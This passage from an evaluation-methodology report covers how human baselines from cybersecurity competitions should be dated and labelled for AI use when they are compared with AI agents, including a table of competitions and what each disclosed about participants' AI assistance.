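| Human teams in AI vs. Humans | March 2025 | Not reported |
| Human-only teams in NeuroGrid | November 2025 | Entered as human-only; no published check |
| Teams in Tang and colleagues' competition | Study published in 2026 | Organisers gave 41 of 95 participants an assistant |
| Teams in Hack The Box's corporate competition | 2026 | Declared agents in 54 teams; other use unknown |

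Human baseline results should be dated by when people did the work, not when the evaluator downloaded the results. A first-solve time from 2021 stays the same, but a platform's total pass rate in 2026 can combine results from before and after chatbots became common. Evaluators should ask the platform to split such a total by date. If it can't, they should label the participants' AI use as mixed or unknown.

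The label should also distinguish a chatbot that explains an error message from an agent that solves the whole challenge. "AI allowed" covers both, and teams in the same competition may use AI very differently. Where organisers ban AI, the label should state whether anyone checked that teams complied.

People in older baselines almost certainly worked without modern AI, but older challenges carry a higher risk of contamination. New challenges reduce that risk, but participants are more likely to have had AI help. An evaluator who needs both new challenges and an unassisted human baseline will probably have to supervise the participants, for example by providing computers without access to AI tools. Evaluators who want to compare an agent with current professional practice can allow those tools, as long as they record which ones each team used and how much it spent on them.
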